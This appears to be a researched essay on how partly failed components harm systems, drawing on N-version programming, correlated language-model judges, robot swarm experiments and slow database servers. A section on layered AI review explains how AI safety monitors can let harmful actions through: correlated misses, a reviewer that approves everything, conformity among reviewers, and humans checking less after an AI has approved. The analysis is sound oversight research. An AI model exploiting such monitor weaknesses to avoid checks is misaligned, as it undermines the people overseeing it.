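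A reader's comment on StorageMojo gives a rare example of the same kind of component failing both completely and partially in one network. Staff at a large newspaper tested their duplicated network by switching off a core router, and traffic moved to another with little delay. Later, the active core switch developed a memory fault, shut down the bad memory and kept running, but crippled all traffic. The comment is an anonymous recollection and therefore weak evidence, but it shows why a test that only switches components off can mislead.

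### Programs written separately

These calculations all assume that failures are independent, which is often reasonable for parts that wear out physically. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* accepts this assumption for hardware but warns that it doesn't automatically hold for mistakes in software. Three copies of one program will all go wrong on the same input.

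*N*-version programming is an attempt to restore independence. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run at once, and a majority vote decides the output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing wouldn't remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

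Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 127 cases with multiple failures would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

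About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and in their preliminary analysis every shared fault turned up at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Nobody had copied these mistakes; competent people tend to go wrong on certain parts of the problem.

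The result was controversial enough that the pair later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accuses some supporters of *N*-version programming of misdescribing their work. Their actual conclusion was that voting may still help, but by less than the theory predicts. They had tested only one small problem, mostly with programmers who had little professional experience.

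Shared mistakes also undermine a common way of making a faulty system stop safely, which is to compare the outputs of two programs. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's flap controls, which ran two different programs and disconnected if the outputs differed by too much, and a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. Both designs turn a wrong value into a safe stop unless the two programs make the same mistake, in which case their outputs match and the error goes undetected.

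*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages were combined into 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

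Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across every possible group of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, while the rest failed about 416 times each. Voting eliminated the faults found in only one program, including those of the worst program, which had failed 10,469 times. It did almost nothing about a mistake that many programs shared, which was to measure the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, as the specification required.

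Results were similar on other programming tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, most of them small or older, attempt 224 contest problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain expected if the solutions had failed independently. When all five solutions came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Failures coincided most on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a backup would be most useful.

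For very reliable systems, nobody can directly check whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability levels life-critical software needs. If two programs fail together once in a billion hours, a tester running one pair would wait an average of about 114,000 years to see it happen.

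### Language models that share mistakes

Panels of language models also depend on models from different companies making different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 71 models answering about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Errors were more alike between models from the same company and, more surprisingly, between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

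Newer language models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right about 92% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 98.2% of the time, but the majority vote of these three was right 93.3% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

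A standard formula converts such a correlation, *ρ*, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the formula gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. This number measures how much independent evidence the panel supplies but doesn't predict how often its vote is right. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, better than the six alone but worse than the three judges from different companies.

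Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine models from seven families with the majority opinion of a hundred people on whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. On the main set of questions, the panel agreed with the people 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. False reassurance is perhaps a more serious risk. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, where independence would predict 99.99%, so their unanimous answers were wrong about 900 times as often as expected.

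A vote of fifteen models also did worse than the best single model in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), answering 84.3% of legal questions correctly against 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%. Comparing a vote with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because an operator usually learns which model was best only after somebody has marked the answers. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model betting against each other on forecasting questions were right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.

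People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the average correlation between the forecasting errors of three companies' models at 0.77, and cites earlier work that puts it between 0.1 and 0.3 for human forecasters.

All these figures face a serious objection. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that "too much" agreement has no meaning until somebody defines independence, and that part of the agreement may reflect hard questions. Suppose half the questions are so easy that no model misses them, and each model independently misses 20% of the rest. Each model is then wrong on 10% of all questions. Multiplying these rates predicts that two models will both be wrong on 1% of questions, but they are both wrong on 2%, even though they share no flaw. Knight and Leveson's baseline has the same weakness because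 it treats every test case as equally hard.

Difficulty, as researchers have measured it, doesn't seem to explain most of the overlap. Kohli sorted the questions by how much people disagreed about them, and on the main set this accounted for between 7% and 14% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Hossain and colleagues used weaker models' errors as a measure of difficulty, and the correlation between leading models hardly changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Both measures are rough. A question can be hard for every language model and easy for people. For somebody relying on a vote, the overlap matters more than its cause. The cause becomes more important when choosing a remedy, because a different model won't help with a question that every model gets wrong.

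These models were all working normally, so the experiments test the assumption of independence and provide little direct evidence about degraded components. They are still relevant to what happens when a judge goes wrong, because a panel equivalent to 1.4 independent judges has little capacity to outvote a bad one.

### Layers of AI review

The idea that several AI reviewers make a system safe depends on the same arithmetic. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that if an agent makes a mistake on 5% of steps, a vote of five agents is wrong on about 0.12% of steps. They report reducing this to 3.4 mistakes per million by using up to thirteen agents when the vote is close.

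Patel and colleagues justify the design partly by treating wrong answers as crashes, arguing that the agents aren't trying to defeat the vote. But wrong answers defeat a vote far more often than crashes do. If five agents each crash 5% of the time, all five crash together about three times in ten million. If each instead answers wrongly 5% of the time, a wrong majority forms about 3,700 times as often. The mislabelling doesn't change their figures, because their calculation uses the voting formula.

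The paper reports a correlation of 0.08 between models from different families, far lower than Hossain and colleagues found, and gives a formula for the effect of correlation. For thirteen agents, the formula gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 0.4%, or 4,000 per million, far above 3.4 per million. The paper also claims that the method can tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but that figure comes from an algebra error. Solving the formula correctly for thirteen agents gives a limit of about 0.00005.

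Layered safeguards can be useful even when the layers aren't independent. If any reviewer can block an action, a harmful action gets through only when all of them miss it, and adding a reviewer can't make that more likely as long as the others work as before. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 1% get through. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, as the leading judges' errors did, 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09, or about 6%, get through. That is about six times the rate expected under independence, but still well below the 10% that would get past a single reviewer. The main drawback of adding reviewers is more false alarms.

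Failures should overlap less between layers of different kinds. A fixed limit on payments, for example, isn't affected when a language model misreads an invoice. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families may overstate a system's diversity, and recommends measuring how the models behave and checking those measurements against actual failures.

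A reviewer that approves everything is the degraded component in this arrangement. When any single reviewer can block, it is exactly as useful as having no reviewer. It is worse than having none only if its approval changes what someone or something else does.

Under majority voting, a degraded component can be more dangerous than a failed one. Suppose three reviewers each catch 90% of harmful actions, and an action needs two approvals to proceed. If their misses are independent, 2.8% of harmful actions get through. If one reviewer starts approving everything, a harmful action needs only one more approval, and 19% get through. If that reviewer crashes instead and the system still requires two approvals, only 1% get through, though the remaining two reviewers may also block more good actions. If a coin flip settled ties between those two, 10% of harmful actions would get through, which is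 still fewer than with the degraded reviewer.

Another example is a rule that holds every action until all reviewers have answered. If a reviewer crashes, the work stops, which is disruptive, but somebody will investigate. A reviewer that approves everything lets the work continue, so nobody has a reason to check that reviewer.

People may also check less carefully when something else has checked first. For example, an engineer might catch 80% of harmful actions when working alone but only 50% of those that an AI reviewer has already approved. If the reviewer approves everything, the share of harmful actions that get through rises from 20% to 50%. The reviewer would have to catch 60% of harmful actions itself to bring that share back to 20%. These numbers are invented, but whenever people check less carefully for this reason, the reviewer must catch some minimum share of harmful actions before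 adding it reduces the number that get through.

AI reviewers can affect one another in the same way if they see each other's verdicts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this conformity bias. Agents can reinforce one another's errors and produce a false consensus, so the paper lists conformity bias separately from the weaknesses that similar models share.

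A reviewer can have this effect on some mistakes without approving everything. Kim and colleagues used language models to mark other models' answers, and found that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. Such a reviewer could catch nine out of ten mistakes planted in a test and still approve nearly every mistake it shares with the model under review.

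## Experiments with robot swarms

Whoever writes a reliability model decides how much harm a partial fault does, but an experiment can measure that harm by breaking the same component of the same system in two different ways. Some of the most direct measurements come from robot swarms, which are groups of simple robots that have no leader and react only to what is near them. Swarm robotics researchers often assumed that these groups would tolerate failures well, because any robot can take another's place.

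Winfield and Nembrini's three-state formula assumed that a single robot with dead motors and a working radio makes the whole group fail. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested a similar fault on ten e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots.

### A beacon that no single robot can locate

The ten robots had to travel together to an infrared beacon. Each robot can sense whether the beacon's light is falling on it, but not which direction the light comes from or how far away the beacon is. A robot standing behind others is in their shadow and senses no light. The group nevertheless moves towards the beacon, because each robot follows three rules:

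1. If another robot or an obstacle is too close, move away from it.
2. If 2.5 seconds have passed without such a manoeuvre, turn towards the centre of the neighbouring robots.
3. When lit by the beacon, keep a slightly larger distance from others than when in shadow.

The lit robots are mostly at the front. They keep a larger distance than the robots behind them, so they edge forwards, and the others follow them under the second rule. The swarm drifts towards the light at about 12 centimetres a minute. This drift requires at least five robots.

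Each robot finds the centre of the group by detecting the infrared flashes that its neighbours emit 80 times a second. A robot that has lost all power stops flashing, so the others steer around it as an obstacle. If only its motors have failed, it keeps flashing, and the others still include it when they work out where the centre is. Whenever they get ahead of it, they turn back under the second rule. Bjerknes and Winfield call this "anchoring" the swarm.

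### How long the swarm took to break free

Bjerknes and Winfield deliberately caused both kinds of failure and measured how long the last of the travelling robots took to get clear of the failed one. They call this the swarm's self-repair time, although the failed robot itself is not repaired. For the baseline, they estimated how long the swarm would take to leave a failed robot behind if the failure didn't slow the swarm. They made ten runs for each case.

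| Failed robots, out of ten | Mean time to get clear | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no slowing | 328 s | 174 s |
| One dead | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two dead | 453 s | 172 s |
| One with dead motors only | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two with dead motors only | 1,279 s | Not given; only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

Ten runs are enough to be fairly sure that one partly failed robot delays the swarm more than one dead robot, but not by how much. The measured difference was 492 seconds, and given how much the runs varied, the true difference probably lies between about 190 and 800 seconds. The swarm took 59 seconds longer with one dead robot than in the baseline, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the trials can't show whether a dead robot delays the swarm at all. Dividing the partly failed robot's 551 seconds of extra delay by those 59 seconds is therefore not a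 sound basis for concluding that partial failure is nine times as bad.

With two partly failed robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs. The mean of 1,279 seconds presumably leaves those runs out; if so, it understates the harm. Even in the six successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones. With two dead robots, the swarm always got away. If both kinds of failure were equally likely to cause a breakdown, all four breakdowns would occur in the runs with partly failed robots about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence of a difference, but with only ten runs, the true breakdown rate for partly failed robots could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

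A single run can give the wrong impression. *Swarm Tolerance to Failure* (Winfield, 2008) described a video of a trial in which two of the ten robots lost their motors and the other eight eventually pulled free. Winfield took this as a demonstration of very high fault tolerance, since a fifth of the swarm had failed in the worst possible way. The later paper, based on ten runs, concluded that partial failures undermine the swarm's reliability.

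These trials allow a direct test of the claim about degraded components, because only the kind of failure differed, while the robots, the task and the number of failures stayed the same. They also meet the conditions proposed earlier for special harm, since the healthy robots relied on their neighbours' flashes, couldn't tell that a flashing robot was stuck, and had no way to remove it.

### From ten robots to forty

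Would a larger swarm cope better? Bjerknes and Winfield used a *k*-out-of-*N* model, in which a group of *N* robots works as long as at least *k* of them do. If robots fail at random with a mean time *M* between failures, each is still working after time *t* with probability *p* = *e*^(−*t*/*M*). The group's reliability is the chance that *k* or more are still working:

*R* = the sum, from *i* = *k* to *N*, of C(*N*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *i*)

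C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots out of *N*. Bjerknes and Winfield set *M* to eight hours, based on a two-year study of 13 robots from three other manufacturers. With ten robots and *k* = 5, the fewest robots that can reach the beacon, reliability begins to drop quickly after about 100 minutes, when the swarm has travelled about 12 metres.

This simple version leaves out the time the swarm spends stuck, so Bjerknes and Winfield worked out how that time depends on the swarm's size. The area a swarm covers grows in proportion to the number of robots, *N*, so its diameter grows with √*N*. Its speed is inversely proportional to √*N*, according to an analysis in Bjerknes's doctoral thesis. A robot can fail anywhere in the swarm, so on average the others must travel half a diameter to leave it behind. The time this takes is therefore proportional to *N*. Ten robots needed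 879 seconds, or 87.9 seconds per robot.

A larger swarm also has more failures per hour, so above some size, robots get stuck faster than the swarm can leave them behind. To calculate this limit, Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that a swarm can get free as long as no more than 10% of its robots have failed.

A swarm of 40 robots takes 40 × 87.9 seconds, or about 59 minutes, to get free. In that time, each robot has an 11.5% chance of failing, so the expected number of failures is 4.6, but the swarm can tolerate only four. Its reliability, the chance of four or fewer failures, is about 0.5. The same calculation gives a reliability of about 0.97 for ten robots and 0.9 for 20. If the robots ran for 24 hours between failures instead of eight, a swarm of 70 would have a reliability of 0.9.

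Bjerknes and Winfield calculated these curves only for robots with dead motors. Applying the same formula to completely dead robots, with their measured 38.7 seconds per robot and a limit of 20% (the swarm always escaped from two dead robots in ten), gives a reliability above 0.999 for a swarm of 40. Reliability falls to 0.5 only at about 170 robots. In this model, a large enough swarm stops under either kind of failure, but partial failures stop it at roughly a quarter of the size.

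Nobody has measured any of this in swarms of more than ten robots. The 10% limit comes from the ten-robot trials, as Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge. If a swarm could escape from 20% of its members with dead motors, as it did in six runs out of ten, the size at which reliability falls to 0.5 would rise from 40 robots to about 75. The failure rate comes from different robots, and the model treats every failure as the worst kind, though some real failures would be less harmful ones such as flat batteries. The prediction that larger swarms stay stuck longer is better supported than the figure of 40, but it also depends on the swarm staying roughly circular and slowing down as the thesis describes.

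Large groups do much better in studies where failed robots only stop. In the simulations of *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026), agents spread out to cover an area, and an agent that fails stops moving and covers nothing more. At low failure rates, groups of 1,000 still covered more than a single agent that never failed. *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026) switched off a fifth of the robots in a patrol simulation, and the rest redivided the area and kept patrolling. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) also treats failed robots as absent in its fault tests, and the remaining robots kept the formations their tasks required.

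These results don't contradict the prediction for 40 robots, because the failures they cover don't affect how other robots move. The patrolling robots choose their routes from their own knowledge, so each can keep moving when its neighbours stop. Such tests are common, however, and a designer who relied on them alone would conclude that swarms are robust without having tested the fault that stopped the e-pucks.

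### Most partial faults are mild

Robots can also half work in ways that don't involve dead motors. Before the e-puck trials, Winfield and Nembrini judged how each of six faults would affect each of five tasks in a similar swarm, whose robots stay together by short-range radio instead of infrared. If one of these robots loses contact with another, and too few of its remaining neighbours can still hear the lost one, its program treats this as a sign that it is leaving the swarm, and it turns round.

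| Fault in one or a few robots | Staying together; keeping up the radio network | Moving to the beacon | Avoiding obstacles; surrounding the beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | None | Serious | Serious |
| Radio | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Obstacle sensors | None | None | Minor |
| Beacon sensor | None | None | None |
| Control software | Minor | Serious (worst case) | Serious (worst case) |
| Everything | None | None | None |

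Of the 30 combinations of fault and task, six are serious, nine are minor and 15 have no effect. Winfield and Nembrini call total failure the least serious fault for the swarm, although it is the most serious for the robot itself. These ratings are judgements about how the algorithm should behave, supported by some simulations, and apply when less than about 5% of the swarm is faulty.

The serious cases in the table all involve a robot that stays in one place while still signalling by radio that it is a member of the swarm. Other partial failures are much less harmful. A robot with a broken radio may wander for hours, but the others no longer receive its signal, so they treat it as a moving obstacle. A robot that can't sense the beacon makes no noticeable difference, because the swarm's movement depends on the contrast between many lit robots and many shadowed ones. Even the software fault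 is serious only if it leaves the robot stationary or turning on the spot, which Winfield and Nembrini thought unlikely.

The effect of a motor fault also depends on the task. When the swarm only has to stay together and pass messages, a robot that can't move still does its full share of the work. Switching it off would remove a working radio from the network without any benefit.

### When a dead robot still attracts the others

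Cutting a robot's power stops it from influencing the others only if they rely on a signal that needs power. *Bugs with Features* (Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka, 2025) simulates robots modelled on young locusts that flock by sight. Each robot tries to keep a fixed distance from every neighbour it can see, moving closer to those that are too far away. A robot that has stopped completely still acts as a degraded component in this swarm, because the others can see it and gather round it. The larger the share of stopped robots, the longer the rest took to line up in one direction, and some swarms never did.

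The healthy robots could ignore a stopped neighbour if they could recognise one. But everything shifts in a moving robot's camera view, so the robot can't easily separate its own movement from its neighbour's. Shefi and colleagues borrowed a solution from locusts, which walk in short bursts. Each robot pauses from time to time and flags any neighbour that doesn't move during the pause as a suspect. It then stops being attracted to suspects and only avoids bumping into them.

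Two healthy robots that pause at the same moment will suspect each other, and when all robots consistently avoided their suspects, the swarm broke into groups that went off in different directions. The swarm did better when, at each step, a robot treated a suspect as faulty with a probability of one half, and otherwise as healthy. With 8 of 40 robots stopped, this rule kept the swarm almost as orderly as if every robot knew exactly which others had failed. Because some robots are always paused, the swarm is slower than an ordinary one when few robots are faulty.

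Slow robots are harder to recognise than stopped ones. When Shefi and colleagues cut the speed of 8 of the 40 robots to 30% of normal, the method still improved the swarm's order, but only after they tuned the thresholds for how little movement counts as a fault. Bjerknes and Winfield cite an earlier heartbeat method, inspired by fireflies, in which robots flash in time with one another and remove any member that has failed. It would have missed the e-pucks' motor fault, because a robot that can't move but still flashes on time would look healthy.

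### Wear, corridors and robots that others depend on

Motors and sensors in real robots often fail gradually, as dirt builds up. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) simulated this in swarms of 5, 10 and 20 robots that collect items and carry them to a base. The worn robots went from healthy to failed in about five minutes of a 15-minute run, and O'Keeffe recorded how much the healthy ones collected.

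The faults hardly affected the healthy robots in an open arena where each robot had access to its own position. Ten healthy robots collected a median of 10 items each. When six of the ten had worn motors, the other four collected 11 each.

The result changed when the robots relied on one another to navigate. A robot could locate itself only if a chain of neighbours connected it to the base, and it stood still when the chain broke. Each link depended on how far a robot could sense, so a robot with a worn sensor could strand every robot beyond it. Sensor wear in six out of ten robots lowered the healthy robots' median in the open arena from 10 items to 5. When the swarm also had to pass through corridors, worn motors in two out of ten robots cut the median from 4 to 0. A swarm of 20 had enough spare links to keep its median at 5 with four worn robots.

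O'Keeffe and Millard (2023) found a similar pattern in *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, an earlier study that simulated five robots digging in a passage 80 centimetres wide. Robots with worn digging gear dug more and more slowly until they could no longer dig and stood in the way of robots that could. Worn sensors did little harm while at least one robot could still link the others to the entrance, but when all five had worn sensors, the swarm could no longer determine its position at all.

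These experiments also provide the clearest case in robotics against switching off a faulty component. O'Keeffe tested a policy of shutting down worn robots where they stood and sending out replacements from the base. The abandoned robots became obstacles that could block corridors entirely. In the open arena, they tended to form clusters, because robots steering around one spent more time near it and were more likely to fail there.

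The alternative was to send a worn robot home for maintenance while it could still drive. With an automatic fault detector, this brought in between 64% and 137% more items than shutting robots down, in the open arena with known positions. Most of that advantage came from timing, because the detector flagged robots while they were still fairly useful, which suits sending them home but wastes them if they are shut down. When robots were instead shut down at the best possible moment, the two policies came within 6% of each other in that arena. That moment came when a robot had worn down to between 30% and 60% of full condition, so a degraded robot was worth keeping in service for quite a long time when the only alternative was a dead one in the same place.

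A fault in a robot that no other robot depends on can be almost trivial. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 real robots practise tasks at separate stations and pool what they learn. When one robot lost the connection to a motion sensor in its base, it was back at work in 13 minutes, including an 11-minute restart, and the other 95 kept working. The control software is designed to cut off a failed robot and discard its unfinished attempt, so that incomplete results don't reach the shared training data. This was a single incident in a fleet whose robots don't have to move together, so it provides little evidence about swarms that do.

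### Position errors passed down a formation

In a formation, one robot's error can spread to others. Oğuz, Garone and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive—reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms*, studied formations in which a leader sets the course and almost every other robot keeps its place by using position data from two robots ahead of it. Some robots intermittently send positions that are off by a fixed amount. A follower that acts on such a position moves to the wrong place, which then displaces robots further back.

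In simulations of 200 robots, with a 10% chance of a fault each second, an unprotected formation collapsed almost completely within 25 seconds. Losing robots outright did much less harm in a smaller test. When Oğuz and colleagues removed 5 to 9 robots from a group of 20, the remaining robots rebuilt their network and could always find a backup route for the leader's messages.

The contrast is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the groups differed in size and one test measured positions while the other measured routes. The simulation also makes every undetected error permanent and counts a robot as lost for good once its total error passes a limit. Under those rules, undetected faults at any steady rate will eventually destroy the formation. A real follower might recover its place if it received correct data again.

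In the proposed defence, each robot sets up backup routes to the leader in advance and compares the information it receives by different routes. If the information from most of the backup routes differs from that of the usual route, the robot switches to the backups until the difference disappears. With this method, nearly all of the 200 robots held the formation under the 10% fault rate. When the rate rose to 35% for 20 seconds, about half were lost.

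The method works worst on rare faults. With one faulty robot ahead, it caught about 22% of faults when they occurred 1% of the time, and about 90% when they occurred half the time. A component that is nearly always right is hard to tell from a healthy one with ordinary noise. Oğuz and colleagues assume that the leader is healthy and that at least one route is free of faults, and the method offers no protection if either assumption is false.

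### False reports compared with no reports

Voting can limit the damage that false information does to a robot swarm, and in one experiment it reduced that damage to about the level caused by robots that stay silent. In *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 12 real robots with cheap cameras had to agree on the colour of a landmark. The robots drove up to landmarks, read a tag that marked one landmark as valuable, and reported its colour. Reports of similar colours were grouped into a proposal. The swarm decided on a proposal once robots holding two-thirds of the voting weight had reported on it, and the majority won.

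Pacheco and colleagues programmed between one and four of the robots to misbehave. In some trials, these robots reported the wrong landmarks as valuable and the right one as worthless. In others, they sent no reports. A plain average of all the reports was badly wrong when robots sent false ones. The voting rule rejected every false proposal in these trials and, with up to three misbehaving robots, gave an answer as accurate as a healthy swarm's.

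The time to reach agreement rose with the number of misbehaving robots, at a similar rate whether they sent false reports or none. False reports made extra work because healthy robots had to go and check them. But a robot that votes against a true proposal still counts towards the two-thirds needed for a decision, and the honest majority then outvotes that robot. Silent robots don't count towards the two-thirds, so the others must wait until enough healthy robots have found the landmark, and a single healthy robot stuck against a wall can delay the whole group. Agreement was slowest when misbehaving robots sent false reports about the wrong landmarks and stayed silent about the right one. Robots that blocked the others' view with their bodies caused similar delays, which no voting rule can prevent.

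Waiting for a quorum makes a silent component more harmful, while outvoting false reports makes a degraded one less harmful. Together, these effects can make silence nearly as harmful as degradation. But the voting rule is safe only while misbehaving robots hold no more than a third of the voting weight. If four of twelve robots misbehave, they start with exactly a third, so one honest mistake by another robot can tip a decision. In 400 longer simulated runs with four misbehaving robots, they gained control of the vote five times.

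In the other 395 runs, the swarm grew more resistant because each decision moved voting weight from robots in the minority to robots in the majority. Silent robots lost influence too, as long as each decision also created new weight for robots that voted with the majority. After about five decisions, the average time to agree had fallen from 6 minutes to 3.7.

### Random behaviour and useful failures

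A little random behaviour may do no harm. In *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots*, Heuthe, Panizon and colleagues (2024) trained groups of about 35 laser-steered microrobots, each six thousandths of a millimetre across, to rotate a rod by pushing on its ends. The rod turned just as fast when they replaced up to 20% of the robots' chosen actions with random ones. The robots had learned in a liquid that constantly knocked them about, so their strategy already allowed for much noise.

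When all the robots acted at random half the time, the group kept only 30% of its performance. Removing robots did much less damage. A group of 20 did as well as the full group, and a group of nine, a quarter of the full size, kept about half of the performance.

Heuthe and colleagues deliberately assigned the random actions to different robots at each step. If the same robots had always acted at random, they would have drifted away from the rod and left the others to work as a smaller group. Because each robot was faulty only some of the time, it stayed close enough to get in the way.

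Evidence that faulty robots actively help a group is scarce. The nearest example is O'Keeffe's corridor experiment with five robots that knew their positions. The healthy robots collected a median of 6 items each when none were faulty, and 8 each when two of the five had worn motors. Some of the worn robots had stopped outside the corridors, which left less traffic inside. Crowding also explains why Heuthe's microrobots did worse when the group grew to more than twice its trained size, because they packed so tightly around the rod that they blocked it. In an overcrowded group, a robot that stops helps the others if it is out of their way rather than in a doorway. The gain in O'Keeffe's experiment was only per healthy robot. Three robots collecting 8 items each bring in about 24, fewer than the 30 that five healthy robots would have collected.

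## Experiments that slow down one machine in a cluster

A slow server can go on sending heartbeat messages, much as an e-puck robot can keep flashing after its motors fail. Servers are easier to experiment on than robots, so researchers can repeat a test dozens of times and vary how slow the faulty machine is.

Many of these tests use replicated databases, which keep copies of the same data on several machines. In a common design, one machine is the leader and the others are followers. The leader receives every change, sends it to the followers and confirms it once a majority of the machines have stored it. If the followers stop receiving the leader's heartbeats, they elect a new leader. Clients, the programs that read and change the data, usually stay connected to a server for as long as it responds.

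Such a database recovers quickly from a crash. In *Finding Nemo-Nemo* (2026), researchers crashed the leader of a five-machine group. Throughput, the amount of work done per second, fell to zero until the other machines elected a new leader. It then jumped as the group cleared its backlog, and returned to normal. *Crossword* (2025) reports an equally quick recovery with Raft, a widely used protocol for electing leaders and copying changes. The only delays were the heartbeat timeout, set to 1.5 seconds, and the election.

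If an election takes two seconds in all, the database loses about two seconds' worth of work when its leader crashes. A leader that slows the database by a third loses as much work in six seconds, and the loss continues until another machine replaces it.

### When a milder fault does more harm

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *One-Size-Fits-None*, measured these losses in six widely used systems. Cassandra, HBase and CockroachDB are databases, etcd stores settings for other software, HDFS stores large files, and Kafka passes on streams of messages. In clusters of three to six machines, the researchers slowed one machine at a time, either by dropping 1% to 70% of its network packets or by delaying its network traffic or disk operations by up to a second. They ran each experiment 50 times and compared throughput during the fault with throughput just before it.

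The effect of a network delay depended on the system and the type of work. A delay of one millisecond reduced the throughput of Cassandra, HBase and Kafka by more than a quarter, while etcd and CockroachDB lost that much only at about 100 milliseconds. A delay of 10 milliseconds reduced etcd's throughput by 85% when clients only read data, but by 15% when they only wrote it.

More surprisingly, a worse fault did not always do more harm. In half of the systems, heavier packet loss did less damage than lighter loss. Some longer delays also did less damage than shorter ones:

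| System and fault | Shorter delay | Throughput lost | Longer delay | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CockroachDB, slow disk | 10 ms | 48% | 1 s | 44% |
| CockroachDB, slow disk, ten machines, reads only | 100 ms | 82% | 1 s | 34% |
| Kafka, slow network | 10 ms | 74% | 1 s | 68% |

The first row is questionable because an appendix to the same paper reports a 72% loss for CockroachDB with the one-second delay. The ten-machine result is a much clearer example.

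Lu and colleagues trace the effect in etcd and CockroachDB to leader elections. A mildly slow leader still sends its heartbeats on time, so it remains leader and slows the whole cluster. A very slow leader misses them, so the followers replace it and the database recovers within a few seconds.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a leader sends ten heartbeats a second and its followers call an election after missing ten in a row. If the network loses heartbeats at random, the followers will take an average of about 11 seconds to replace the leader when 70% are lost, but about 35 years when 10% are lost. Real networks resend lost messages, which changes both figures, but the milder fault can still last far longer.

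An election doesn't always solve the problem. *Towards Reliable Cloud Systems* (Do, 2014) found that in ZooKeeper, a service similar to etcd, a leader with a slow network card could become so congested that it lost all its connections, which triggered an election. But losing the connections also cleared the congestion, so the old leader could be a candidate again. It was likely to win because ZooKeeper favours the candidate with the most recent data.

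A leader can also be stuck and still send heartbeats normally. *Understanding and Detecting Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bugs in Cloud Systems* (Dong, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a ZooKeeper bug in which the leader locked a piece of data while sending it over a slow network card. Requests to change the data had to wait for the lock, but a separate part of the program kept sending heartbeats. If the slow card had blocked the heartbeats too, the followers would have elected a new leader.

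### One slow follower

In a three-machine etcd cluster, one slow follower reduced throughput by up to 68%. With packet loss, slow followers reduced throughput by 45% and slow leaders by 31%, even though a slow follower should matter less because a majority can confirm a change without it.

Lu and colleagues argue that a slow follower, or even a crashed one, should reduce such a cluster's throughput by at most a third. They inferred this limit rather than measuring it, as they report no crash test alongside the slow-follower test. Their reasoning is plausible because they had loaded the machines so heavily that the other two could do little extra work. A crash should therefore remove about as much throughput as the follower had been contributing. This assumes that clients quickly stop using a crashed server.

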